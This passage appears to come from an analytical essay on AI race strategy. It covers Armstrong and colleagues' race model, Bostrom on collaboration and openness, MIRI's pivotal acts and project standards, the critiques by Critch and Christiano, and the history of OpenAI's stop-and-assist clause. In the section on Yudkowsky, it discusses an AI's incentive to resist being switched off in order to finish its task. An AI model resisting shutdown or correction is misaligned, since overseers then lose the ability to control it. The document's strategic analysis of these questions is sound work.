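4. Cutting corners is therefore worthwhile if *s* − *D* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*.

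The leader can set its safety as high as *D*/*e* and still win. Any higher would tempt the runner-up to overtake. If *D* is at least as large as *e*, the leader can choose complete safety and still win. Armstrong and colleagues get the same result, but write the lead as Δ instead of *D*.

| Lead *D* | Enmity *e* | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster | Runner-up's payoff from overtaking or standing aside |
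|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 90% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% | 0.1 |

The last column shows that the runner-up gains nothing by overtaking, which is why each leader stops where it does. If the leader in the second row raised its safety from 0.6 to 0.8, the runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.5. The runner-up would do better that way than by standing aside, which would be worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

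In this model, a lead increases safety, but how much depends on enmity, or how badly each team wants the other to lose. Halving enmity increases the leader's safety as much as doubling its lead. At maximum enmity, a team that is ahead by 0.3 still knowingly builds an AI that will probably cause a disaster, because it considers losing as bad as the disaster.

### More teams and more information

To find the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill matters a lot compared with risk-taking, and raising it always makes the race safer. They then varied the number of teams and what the teams know. With μ at 2 and enmity at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

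| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows nothing about capabilities assumes it has the same chance of winning as every other team. With five teams, it will probably lose anyway, so it has less to lose by taking risks. If teams know only their own capabilities, the weak ones take risks. If they know every team's capabilities, the leader has to take risks whenever the runner-up is close behind.

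The researchers were surprised that information made things worse, and the result complicates the hope that a leader will relax once it knows it is ahead. In the model, a leader does relax when it can see a wide gap, but close races are common enough that teams are safer on average without the information. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that real AI teams were close to this state of ignorance, because they knew their own resources but had little idea how hard AI would be to build.

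Both findings have exceptions. If both μ and enmity are low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capabilities than only their own. With two teams and both values at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% if teams know everyone's capabilities and 78% if they know only their own. More teams can also reduce the risk slightly if each knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. *Superintelligence* summarised both findings without these exceptions.

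Armstrong and colleagues suggested building trust, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims and encouraging teams to merge. They also suggested steering research toward methods where skipping precautions saves little time. They did not recommend helping the leading team pull further ahead.

### Time and ignorance

The model does not include time. *D* measures capability, so a lead of a given number of months counts for more when AI is improving quickly. If capability rises by 0.05 a month, a six-month lead equals 0.3. If it rises by 0.2 a month, the same lead equals 1.2, which is enough for complete safety at any level of enmity the model allows. Taken literally, the model implies that a fast takeoff makes a careful leader safer.

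That conclusion assumes that what a developer gives up for safety is also measured in capability. Some precautions take the same amount of time however fast the AI improves, because people have to run tests, understand the results and fix the problems they find. If the necessary work takes a year, a six-month lead covers half of it, whatever the speed of takeoff. A faster takeoff may widen the capability gap between the leader and its rivals while leaving all of them less time to notice a mistake.

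The model also omits alignment difficulty, but a simple version is easy to add. Suppose each unit of safety lowers the score by *k* units instead of one. The same steps then give the leader a safety level of *D*/(*ke*). With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, raising *k* from 1 to 3 lowers the leader's safety from 0.6 to 0.2. Lower enmity would offset some of the loss.

This still assumes that the leader knows how safe its precautions make it. In the model, a team that chooses a safety level of 0.6 gets an AI with exactly a 60% chance of success. A real developer may not know whether its tests detect the dangerous failures. If its precautions are only half as effective as it believes, the chance of disaster is 70% instead of 40%, and it will not learn this from the race. Rivals can also overrate their own precautions, which makes them more willing to overtake. Because every team in the model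 judges risk correctly, the model cannot account for Shulman and Armstrong's worry that the most optimistic competitor is the most likely to take the lead.

It also counts any safe outcome as a success, whichever team wins. Enmity measures how much the teams mind losing to one another, but the rest of the world makes no decisions and receives no payoff.

### Bostrom's case for working together

Bostrom preferred collaboration to a race. He thought it would leave more time for safety, encourage developers to share ideas about controlling AI and reduce the danger of war. In a race, a country that was falling behind might attack the leader's project, and the leader might strike first to prevent this. He also thought a broad collaboration would probably share the benefits more widely, which was only fair because a project to build superintelligence puts everybody at risk, including people who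 never agreed to it.

Yet his analysis also gave reasons to value a leader with a secure advantage. He considered a case in which the first human-level machines were emulations, computer copies of human brains. If these minds were careful and cooperative, and ran 100,000 times faster than people, a six-month lead would give them 50,000 years of thinking time to work out how to build safe AI. If the leader used those six months to form a singleton, the emulations could have as long as they liked.

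Bostrom allowed that a faster takeoff, though more dangerous while it lasted, might have the advantage of making a singleton more likely, and a singleton could prevent the wars and technology races that might follow. Whether that was worth the extra risk depended on how bad those later conflicts would be. He also noted that collaboration before a fast takeoff could leave the world less united afterwards. Several projects might finish at about the same time, or countries might run a joint project but refuse to let it govern them.

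An international project would be hard to set up. A country that thought it could succeed alone would be tempted to try, and members might apply what they learned to secret projects of their own. Bostrom recalled that when Reagan offered to share missile-defence technology with the Soviet Union, Gorbachev did not believe him because the Americans would not even share their technology for milking cows.

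Starting a joint project early would make it easier to agree to share the prize, because no one would yet know who was going to win. But it might also speed up AI before anyone knew how to control it, a problem related to the question of openness that Bostrom took up later. For the time being, he therefore proposed a moral norm that developers should build superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. A company could adopt a "windfall clause", agreeing to share with everyone any profits above a very high ceiling, perhaps a trillion dollars a year. Agreeing to this in advance would cost the company almost nothing, since it was very unlikely ever to make that much.

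## Pivotal acts, the smallest task a single project would need to do

In 2008 Yudkowsky wanted the first powerful AI to look after humanity's whole future. By 2017 he and his colleagues at MIRI wanted it only to keep anyone else from building an AI that destroyed the world, so that people could settle everything else without hurrying. They called a limited task of this kind a pivotal act. They still wanted a careful project to build AGI first, but they now thought alignment was so hard that no project could give its first AGI the right goals about everything, so they looked for the least a project would have to get right.

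### Working back from a good outcome

MIRI had earlier placed more of its hope in the field as a whole. In the optimistic scenarios in MIRI (2016), researchers formed a community, agreed on what the problems were, built formal tools for them and moved toward shared good practice. MIRI (2017) gave the decisive role to one project. MIRI's staff worked backward from a good long-run future, asking at each step what would most likely have come before.

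1. People need a long, stable period to work out what a good future is, because anyone who decides in a hurry will probably make catastrophic mistakes.
2. Before that, somebody has to end the "acute risk period", in which one project or another might build an AGI that causes a catastrophe.
3. The likeliest means is a technology that AGI systems develop by carrying out a small set of scientific and engineering tasks.
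4. Developers therefore need an aligned AGI with only the capabilities those tasks require, since each extra capability makes alignment substantially harder.
5. A trustworthy project must have a large enough lead to spend a lot of time on safety, and must understand in detail how its system solves problems.
6. Leading researchers must steer early toward kinds of AI that people can understand, because most other kinds would take years to align afterwards.

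According to *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, at least two people mistook the list for MIRI's own plan to build AGI. The list described what MIRI would be least surprised to see if things went well, and MIRI itself was working on the last step. MIRI used "minimal aligned AGI" to mean a system that could do very little and had received a great deal of safety work, but other readers thought it meant doing as little alignment work as possible.

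### What counts as pivotal

*Pivotal act*, an entry on the alignment reference site Arbital, defines the term as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. Researchers also used "pivotal" for catastrophes until about 2021, but now use it only for good outcomes.

The definition is deliberately strict because a researcher who wants a grant can connect almost any topic to AI risk. They could argue, for example, that driverless cars cause unemployment, which slows growth, which makes countries hostile and leads them to race to build AI. Each link may be real, but the research is only one small influence among many.

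Arbital compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck until an ace turns up. The aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for disastrous. A card that raised the share of red aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal. A card that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51%, or one that cured cancer, would be very welcome but only helpful, because the dealing would go on as before.

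A pivotal act can leave alignment for people to solve afterward. In one of Arbital's examples, a limited AI copies fifty researchers into computers and runs them 10,000 times faster than ordinary people. The copies would then have about 190 years to work on alignment for every week that passed outside.

Arbital lists a unified world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies as only a borderline pivotal act. Such a government could hold back dangerous projects for as long as its monitoring worked, but alignment would still be unsolved. It would also be a permanent institution, whereas a project performs a pivotal act once, at least in principle.

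It is hard to find an act that would end the danger from other projects and still make the AI much safer to build. A navigation app is safe but cannot end that danger, and most tasks that could end it seem to require general intelligence.

### The standards for a project

In 2017 an AI researcher asked Yudkowsky what a good AGI project would look like. MIRI published his answer, *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, in 2022. It grades projects on six standards.

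| Standard | What Yudkowsky considered adequate |
|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Everyone in charge, including the whole board, understands how difficult and dangerous alignment is. |
| Closure | All staff agree to keep the research secret, and learn only what they need to know. |
| Security | Even a major government could not quietly steal the work without an unusual effort. |
| Common good | The leaders are committed to what humanity would want on reflection, and put avoiding harm first. |
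| Alignment mindset | Someone able to invent deep new safety measures leads the technical work, with almost unlimited authority. |
| Resources | The project can be two years ahead of anyone else. |

He wanted such a long lead because he expected at least a year in which the project had an AGI but could not yet align it, even for a minimal act. During that time, anyone who obtained the code could remove the safeguards, run it at full power and destroy the world. He also thought a rival could use leaked ideas to build an unaligned AGI with a tenth of the labour. The 2008 plan put the safety work before takeoff, but much of it would now come after the AGI existed, so the project needed a lead long enough to finish it.

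Even this limited job would give a project open-ended power over other AGI projects. Yudkowsky expected the first such AGI to be far weaker than a superintelligence and unable to defend anyone against one. Its operators would therefore have to keep watching every other AGI project and hold a veto over what those projects did. He thought that if they used the veto badly, for example by denying rights to digital minds, the result could be worse than extinction.

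These standards also count against some forms of cooperation. Armstrong and colleagues had suggested that competing teams merge. Yudkowsky pointed out that a merged project is only as secure as its weaker half, because it includes people whom one of the teams never screened. He liked the idea of a single global project that could spend ten extra years on alignment, but told people not to try to create one, because he saw no way to give it trustworthy leaders and expected the attempt to produce a more dangerous competitor.

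Neither he nor MIRI thought any existing project was adequate. He thought DeepMind's resources made it the obvious candidate, but he rated both DeepMind and OpenAI very low on alignment mindset. He admitted he could not give outsiders clear instructions for improving their alignment mindset, and said that in practice a project would probably have to trust him or Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director. This is a serious weakness in a plan to give one group a veto over everyone else, because outsiders could not tell whether the group deserved it.

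### MIRI's own secrecy

MIRI applied a version of closure to its own research. In *2018 Update* (2018), Soares announced that MIRI would keep most new results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. MIRI was trying to clear up basic confusions about what it means to aim a powerful AI at a goal, and it could not tell in advance whom the answers would help.

Soares argued that MIRI should share its insights about alignment widely if they are like interval arithmetic, which tracks the error in a computer's calculations without making them faster. But publishing them might also help careless developers if they are more like probability theory, which was central to the discovery of modern machine learning. Researchers who worried about this had also begun to avoid whole areas of thought, and reported thinking more freely in private.

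He expected substantial drawbacks, including fewer recruits, less outside criticism and more difficulty raising money. One advantage was that MIRI could later choose to share a finding only with groups committed to the common good and serious about security. In a comment on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), a staff member confirmed that MIRI had closed its research for fear of speeding up progress toward superintelligence. The policy fits the plan for one trusted project, but it makes it harder for outsiders to find the hidden flaws that later worried Wei Dai.

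By 2018, the case for a single leader depended on one project being at least a year ahead, leaking nothing, and being able to align an AI for one task long before anyone could align one for every task. It also depended on the rest of the world being unable or unwilling to stop dangerous projects by ordinary means.

### Critch on what the intention does

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, accepted that AGI could cause extinction and that letting every project continue would be unsafe. But in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) he argued that this did not mean the first successful developer should shut down the others by force.

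His main point was that the harm begins years before anyone acts. A company with this plan has to hire people who will tolerate hostility toward the rest of the world. Those people will find it hard to work with other institutions and, as the company grows, to trust each other. Staff who leave will tell competitors about the plan. The competitors will then have reason to fear for their property and even their safety, and will hurry to build the AI first. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, this increases enmity, because a developer minds losing more if it expects the winner to shut it down by force.

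Critch wanted humanity to have a way of disabling runaway AI systems in an emergency, but he objected to AGI developers planning it. He argued that before a company reaches AGI, it will probably have surprising systems that it can show to influential outsiders, who can then help regulate the technology.

One commenter replied that people who favour pivotal acts picture a world where most institutions do not care about the danger, and that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. Critch answered in part with *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), which proposed that several states and companies each bring about part of the change. His example was a worldwide defence system that shuts down equipment running rogue AI. Different institutions would design it and install it in different countries.

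In a comment on Critch's post, Yudkowsky asked who would monitor every computer in the world and what would happen to countries that refused. He thought Critch's proposal sounded less frightening than his own only because it was vaguer. Rob Bensinger of MIRI added that extra steps would slow the most careful projects when delay would be most harmful, and that making the subject taboo would leave people unprepared if a pivotal act proved necessary. The researcher Jan Kulveit objected that the concept leads people to overlook many small changes that could together shift the outcome. He gave a planned pivotal act about a 2 to 5% chance of being the solution.

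Yudkowsky's questions show that spreading the work among institutions does not remove the coercion, but they do not rebut Critch's point about rivals, which holds even if governments turn out to be useless. A developer that plans a pivotal act makes the race more dangerous whether or not it succeeds, and the plan is worth the added danger only if the alternatives are very poor.

### Christiano on gradual help

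In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano agreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky that AI might seize power abruptly and that persuading the world not to build it would be very hard. But he called the idea of a pivotal act misguided, because he thought many aligned AI systems could each reduce the danger a little. They could speed up alignment research, demonstrate the risk convincingly, and take up resources and opportunities that an unaligned AI would otherwise use to grow.

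He also questioned whether the act could stay limited. A company strong enough to restrict everyone's computers would be strong enough to dictate a new world order, and existing states would be right to see it as a threat to their existence. Yudkowsky's own account of a permanent veto supports this. Christiano thought Yudkowsky underestimated how strongly governments would respond. He also thought that preferring this route to ordinary political influence required extreme confidence about how politics would go.

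Much of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano came from their views on takeoff speed. Christiano expected AI to become very useful for research before it became catastrophically dangerous, which would leave time for its help to accumulate. Yudkowsky also thought people could not verify the work of an AI much smarter than they were, while Christiano thought that in almost every field it is far easier to check an answer than to produce one. Vanessa Kosoy's *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* (2023) suggests the term "AI defense system" instead of "pivotal act". The term leaves the form of the defense open but still requires an aligned AI capable enough to be part of it.

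### From one project to a halt

Christiano was replying partly to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. Yudkowsky still believed that somebody had to perform a pivotal act. He estimated that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well, and weaker ones would follow. His usual example of a sufficient act was destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI runs on. He did not advocate this, and meant the example to slightly overestimate the power required.

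But he now thought no developer could do such a thing safely. If people understood a way to stop every rival, they could already use it without an AGI. The AI would therefore have to find plans that people could not have found or fully checked, and an AI able to do that could also kill everyone.

Yudkowsky saw two ways of aligning such a system and considered both unworkable. Developers could give it exactly the goals humanity would endorse on reflection, as in the Friendly AI plan, but this was much too complicated to get right on the first attempt. Or they could make it "corrigible", meaning that it lets people correct it or switch it off even though its goals are incomplete. A limited task calls for a corrigible AI, and he thought this approach was the less hopeless of the two. But an AI cannot finish its task once somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to resist whatever its goal,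 with few exceptions. MIRI had tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would accept being shut down. Christiano thought this was weak evidence of the problem's difficulty, because MIRI was small and society had put very little effort into solving it.

If nobody can align even a limited AGI, the leading project can do nothing useful with its lead. In Yudkowsky's example, DeepMind discovers that its system is planning to kill everyone and refuses to run it, but Facebook's AI laboratory destroys the world two years later.

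MIRI changed its strategy accordingly. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), it announced that public communication and policy were now its top priority, though it would still support some technical research. In its communications strategy that May, MIRI (2024) said its objective was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. By the end of the year, MIRI (2024) considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments jointly suspended that development.

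MIRI gave up on finding a good leader because it was pessimistic about alignment, but that pessimism only partly explains why MIRI turned to governments. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argued that restraint by the powerful developers would only postpone disaster unless progress in chips and software stopped everywhere. By 2024, MIRI had also become relatively more hopeful that governments could agree to a very long halt.

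MIRI still saw a role for a leading country. *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (Harlan, 2024) reports that Bensinger disagreed with Leopold Aschenbrenner, arguing that the United States should lead an international alliance to halt progress toward superintelligence instead of racing to build it. Leading such an alliance depends more on diplomatic influence than on having the best AI. But the questions Yudkowsky had put to Critch apply here too, since the alliance would have to find hidden computers and decide what to do about countries that refused to join.

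## From open distribution to the stop-and-assist clause at OpenAI

MIRI wanted one careful project to get far enough ahead to stop the others. In December 2015 a group that included the investor Sam Altman and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, founded OpenAI with nearly the opposite aim, which was to get powerful AI to so many people that nobody could use it to dominate the rest. By April 2018 OpenAI expected to publish less of its research, and promised to help a rival build AGI first if that rival was careful and close enough to succeeding.

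### The case for many AIs

OpenAI's launch statement, reproduced in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), described a non-profit that would encourage its researchers to publish papers and code and would share any patents with the world. The founders wrote that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills" and spread as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words the next day, but the version now on the company's website (OpenAI, 2015) lacks "safely".

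Musk and Altman explained their reasoning to the journalist Steven Levy. Musk thought that many AIs would probably be better than a few. Levy asked whether a "Dr. Evil" could also use OpenAI's work. Altman answered that most people are good and can together contain the bad ones, and that many AIs would stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He was more afraid of a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or a bad actor controlled it.

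This argument works if AI systems do what their users want and improve gradually enough for many people to hold systems of similar strength. Yudkowsky's majoritarian case of 2008, in which most AIs are Friendly and protect people from the few that are not, depended on similar conditions.

The founders' private correspondence, collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, shows that they also wanted to be first. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit. A month later he described the mission as creating the first general AI and using it to empower individuals. Under his plan, five people would decide how to apply the technology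 when the right use was not obvious. In November he proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity.

Under this plan OpenAI would win the race and then distribute whatever results a small board judged safe. In a milder version of the same idea, the public statement said the world would need a leading research institution willing to put a good outcome for all above its own interest, and that OpenAI hoped to become one.

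### Openness and the careless developer

Six days after OpenAI's launch, the blogger Scott Alexander criticised its plan for open distribution in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He imagined a version of the 1920s in which people fear that one country will monopolise uranium and, with it, the atomic bomb. Their physicists then discover a bomb that anyone can make from car parts, but that destroys half the world if the builder makes a mistake. To prevent a monopoly, they send the instructions to every household.

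His argument about AI concerns two developers. Dr. Good tests her AI until she is confident it is safe, while Dr. Amoral wants to finish first.

1. Building an AI without checking its behaviour is quicker than building one and testing it for years, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race.
2. Dr. Good therefore needs an unfair advantage, such as having all the best researchers on her team.
3. If she publishes her results, Dr. Amoral gets them without doing the work, and can switch on an AI while she is still testing hers.
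4. The most careless developer with enough hardware therefore sets the pace for everyone.

Alexander thought open distribution would be disastrous in a fast takeoff, because there would be little time between the first useful AI and one that nobody controlled. He suspected that the difference between a cow's intelligence and a person's was mostly a matter of scale. If so, someone with a published program as intelligent as a cow might get one as intelligent as a person just by running a larger version. Testing the smaller program would not show that the larger one was safe, since a superhuman AI would have many more options.

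He also asked when openness would be worth the risk. If AI improves slowly and is easy to control, openness could prevent a monopoly, but he expected competitors and governments to do that anyway, as they had with Microsoft. If AI improves quickly and is easy to control, one user might overpower a government before it could react, which is a reason not to give the research to everybody. If AI improves quickly and is hard to control, openness removes the chance to test it. He did not work through the case where AI improves slowly and is hard to control. Openness could help in that case by letting more outsiders look for flaws, or do harm by giving the code to more developers who are careless.

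Alexander was less careful about concentrated power. He wrote that he would not be very frightened if Google took over the world, and that such outcomes are not on the same scale as extinction. That comparison also depends on how likely each outcome is, which he did not estimate. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) reported that people working on AI safety disagreed about openness, and she considered the fear of concentrating power over AGI justified.

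Bostrom gave a more cautious analysis in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, which was circulating by 2016. He separated the control problem, his name for alignment, from the political problem, which is how to get the people who hold AI to use it for the common good. He argued that if every developer has the same algorithms, the race becomes closer, which makes the control problem worse.

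In a close race, the leader can no longer pause to add safeguards that it can only build once the rest of the AI is working. It also can no longer accept a handicap. If a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer far ahead of its rivals could use the slow version for a while. Having more developers near the front also makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

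Bostrom also doubted that many AIs would keep people safe by restraining one another. Modern humans competed with one another, but this did little to protect the other human species that once shared the planet. AIs built from the same published code might also share a flaw.

He agreed with the founders that openness would make one developer less likely to monopolise the benefits, but he saw an exception. If everything except one last insight is public, a small group that finds that insight could win. If computing power is the main constraint instead, openness gives more influence to whoever can afford the most computing power.

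Bostrom tentatively concluded that openness about code and science increases the long-term danger, while openness about safety methods and goals reduces it. Publishing early does less harm, because the results would probably spread before the final stage anyway. A project could therefore start open and close later. But he pointed out that early openness is not a credible commitment to share advanced AI if the project keeps the option of closing.

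### Less open as AGI approaches

OpenAI's founders discussed this reasoning within weeks of the launch. On 2 January 2016 a correspondent, whose name is blacked out in the published emails, sent Musk a link to Alexander's post and warned that giving AI away might increase the risk to the world. Musk forwarded the message to Altman and OpenAI's technical leaders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever.

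Sutskever replied within the hour. He summarised Alexander's argument that if takeoff is fast and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware to build unsafe AI. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk answered "Yup" five minutes later.

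Sutskever did not say how likely he thought a fast takeoff was. He also gave recruitment as a reason for publishing in the meantime. OpenAI (2024) quoted the email to show that Musk had never understood the mission to require open-source AGI, but the quotation in its text stopped just before the remark about recruitment. This recruitment motive makes OpenAI's early openness weaker evidence about its founders' beliefs, since a laboratory that expected a fast takeoff could still have published to attract researchers.

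OpenAI was partly public about the idea that it might later share less of its research. In March 2016 Brockman drafted answers for *Wired* in which he said that giving research away was the best approach in the short term, but perhaps not in the longer term. He still thought that many agents of roughly equal ability could keep a bad actor in check. On an early mission page, OpenAI likewise said it expected "formal processes for keeping technologies private" when there were safety concerns.

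Musk and Altman argued to Levy that people would be protected by having AIs of their own, whereas in Sutskever's version people have to trust OpenAI to build AGI safely and then share the benefits. Sutskever's version is much closer to the single careful project of 2008, with an added promise about distribution.

### DeepMind, hardware and control

OpenAI's founders feared DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, more than any other project. In February 2016 Musk put DeepMind's chance of success within two or three years at probably more than 10%. He told Brockman that a DeepMind victory would be really bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". This was a competitor's description, and the emails do not include DeepMind's side. A decade later, Musk testified that Google had held all the money, computers and talent in AI, with "no counterbalance" (The Philadelphia Inquirer,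 2026).

In 2017 OpenAI's leaders concluded that they needed far more computing power. In emails that OpenAI (2024) released during its dispute with Musk, Sutskever explained that researchers could now combine hundreds of processors in a single experiment, so a laboratory needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before to be competitive. OpenAI had 600 GPUs, and he estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000. He wanted OpenAI to have 5,000 as soon as possible, and eventually an "overwhelming hardware advantage".

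Bostrom's point about computing power applies here. If hardware decides who wins, publishing algorithms will do little to spread power, because the company with the most hardware can use them best. OpenAI therefore had a reason to seek its own lead even if its founders' views about safety had not changed.

Sutskever also thought AGI might arrive abruptly. In July 2017 he wrote that in as little as four years, each overnight experiment might use enough computing power to create a real chance of "waking up to AGI", given the right algorithm. He expected that finding the algorithm would take another two to four years. That month Brockman sketched a path from a non-profit to a company that also made hardware, and then, at an unknown date, to a government project.

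The founders agreed that they needed a for-profit company to raise the money, but they disagreed about who should control it. By OpenAI's account, Musk demanded a majority of the shares, control of the company and to be chief executive. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control" but that this would change quickly, and that he expected to end up with about 25% influence on a 16-member board.

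Brockman and Sutskever came close to accepting the proposed structure. On 20 September 2017 they told Musk that it gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They shared his worry that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an AGI dictatorship, and thought it was a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could create one. They also questioned whether AGI was truly Altman's primary motivation. Musk ended the negotiations that day and resigned as co-chair in February 2018.

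The dispute came to trial in Oakland in April 2026, after Musk accused Altman, OpenAI and others of betraying the non-profit mission. Altman testified that the co-founders felt no single person should control AGI, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). He also said Musk had wanted his own children to inherit control (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). Musk presented himself as the defender of OpenAI's original safety mission.

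The computer scientist Stuart Russell told the court that the first company to develop AGI would have a very big advantage and an increasing lead, according to the Jamaica Gleaner (2026). If Russell is right, the founders' quarrel over control was about a great deal of power. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, as Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported, and did not decide whose account was true.

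### The promise to stop and assist

On 31 January 2018, shortly before Musk left OpenAI, Brockman wrote to him that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". He said OpenAI should make clear that it would not risk destroying the world in a "down-to-the-wire race". He also believed that OpenAI was uniquely on course to solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years.

OpenAI published its charter that April, saying it was concerned that the late stages of AGI development might become a race without time for adequate precautions. It said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details in "case-by-case agreements", but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

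In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, such a promise could help. Suppose the leading team is 0.1 ahead of OpenAI and 0.4 ahead of a third team, and enmity is at its maximum of 1. While OpenAI is competing, the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.1 without being overtaken. If OpenAI drops out, the third team becomes the closest rival, and the leader can raise its safety level to 0.4. OpenAI's help might increase the lead further.

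But if the third team is also only 0.1 behind, OpenAI's withdrawal makes no difference to the leader's safety. One company's promise helps most when the next competitors are far behind that company or have made the same promise. Bostrom's paper on openness had suggested that developers pledge to collaborate, so that each would have something to gain from a rival's success.

The charter does not specify who decides whether the conditions have been met. OpenAI's leaders would presumably decide, although they would have the most to lose by saying yes. They would also need to know a rival's chances of success, which depend partly on research that the rival may be keeping secret.

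The charter also does not define "value-aligned". In 2017 OpenAI's founders thought DeepMind was the competitor most likely to reach AGI first, and Brockman and Sutskever worried that its head could become a dictator. They could hardly have called DeepMind value-aligned without changing their minds. If it did not qualify, the clause would have required nothing of OpenAI in its race with DeepMind, the race that had led the founders to start the company.

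The suggested trigger also works badly when several projects are about equally close to AGI. Suppose three rivals each have an independent 30% chance of building it within two years. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 66%, but no single rival has a better-than-even chance, so OpenAI would keep competing with all three.

If a project has the same chance of finishing every month and a 50% chance of finishing within two years, it has a 16% chance of finishing within six months. But if a sudden advance raises its odds, it might finish before the two companies have agreed on terms.

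Until the stop-and-assist clause is triggered, the charter calls for OpenAI to stay at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, on the grounds that advocating safety is not enough to influence how AGI affects society. It does not commit OpenAI to slowing down if OpenAI itself is in the lead.

### The beliefs behind the clause

The stop-and-assist promise makes most sense if AGI is a recognisable goal that one project will approach before the others, with a year or two of warning. Being first must also matter, either because takeoff is fast or because it stays inside that project. If many companies pass through the same stages a few months apart, it is hard to say when one is close enough for the others to stop.

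The argument for the stop-and-assist clause also depends on alignment being moderately difficult, because that is when extra time helps a careful leader most. The charter has no provision for what to do if alignment is so hard that everyone would have to stop.

The private emails fit these conditions fairly well. Sutskever thought researchers might wake up one morning to find they had built AGI, and Brockman expected broad solutions to safety within three years. The charter, however, calls the timeline to AGI uncertain and predicts that AI will have a broad effect on society before AGI arrives, which is more typical of a slow takeoff.

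### From the charter to the 2026 principles

OpenAI pointed to the clause again in "Planning for AGI and beyond" in February 2023. That month, Altman texted Musk that he thought OpenAI had ensured that neither Google nor anyone else was on a path to unilateral control, according to Internal Tech Emails' *The fate of civilization is at stake* (2026). If he was right, OpenAI had achieved one of its founding aims by becoming a strong competitor, without giving everyone its technology.

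An earlier version of the plan for OpenAI's 2025 restructuring would have dropped the promise by default, according to a comparison by Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed the restructuring. The final version kept the promise along with the rest of the charter. In an agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI committed to having its new for-profit corporation publish the charter.

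80,000 Hours' *OpenAI* describes the commitment as still binding, but it is hard to see how anyone would enforce it, because its main terms are undefined. Not For Private Gain (2026) explains that the agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware also require the corporation's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission in safety and security decisions. A director could cite that duty to argue for helping a rival, but the directors would still have to agree that the rival deserved help.

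On 26 April 2026 OpenAI published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which sets out five new principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It does not include the promise to stop and assist. In the closest passage, OpenAI says it expects periods when it will need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further.

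This is weaker than the 2018 clause in most respects. It has no trigger, it contains a prediction of cooperation but no promise, and it would not require OpenAI to give up its own project to help another. But in one respect it is better suited to a world where alignment is hard, because it allows for OpenAI delaying its own work until the problems are solved. In the 2018 clause, OpenAI assumed that some project would go ahead.

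The new principles return to the 2015 theme of spreading AI widely. Altman wrote that either a handful of companies will control superintelligence or people will hold power in a decentralised way, and that OpenAI wants to put general AI in as many hands as possible. In 2015 this meant publishing research and code, but in 2026 it mainly means giving people access to AI services built on vast computing infrastructure. Users do not control such a service as they would control their own copy of the system, so access does less than a copy would to limit the power of the company that runs the service.

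The principles also reflect a more gradual picture of AI progress. Altman argued that society has to understand and adapt to each level of capability before the next, and that no lab can ensure a good future alone. If AI develops this way, there may be no single point at which a competitor should step aside. Omitting the stop-and-assist clause is consistent with that belief, but also with a leading company's reluctance to promise that it will stop.

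Altman promised to be open about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, but the text does not mention the stop-and-assist clause or explain why it is absent. In its policy agenda that June, OpenAI (2026) said the five new principles guide its work. On 24 June 2026, the charter page still included the promise to stop and assist.

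## Slow takeoff as an argument against a decisive project

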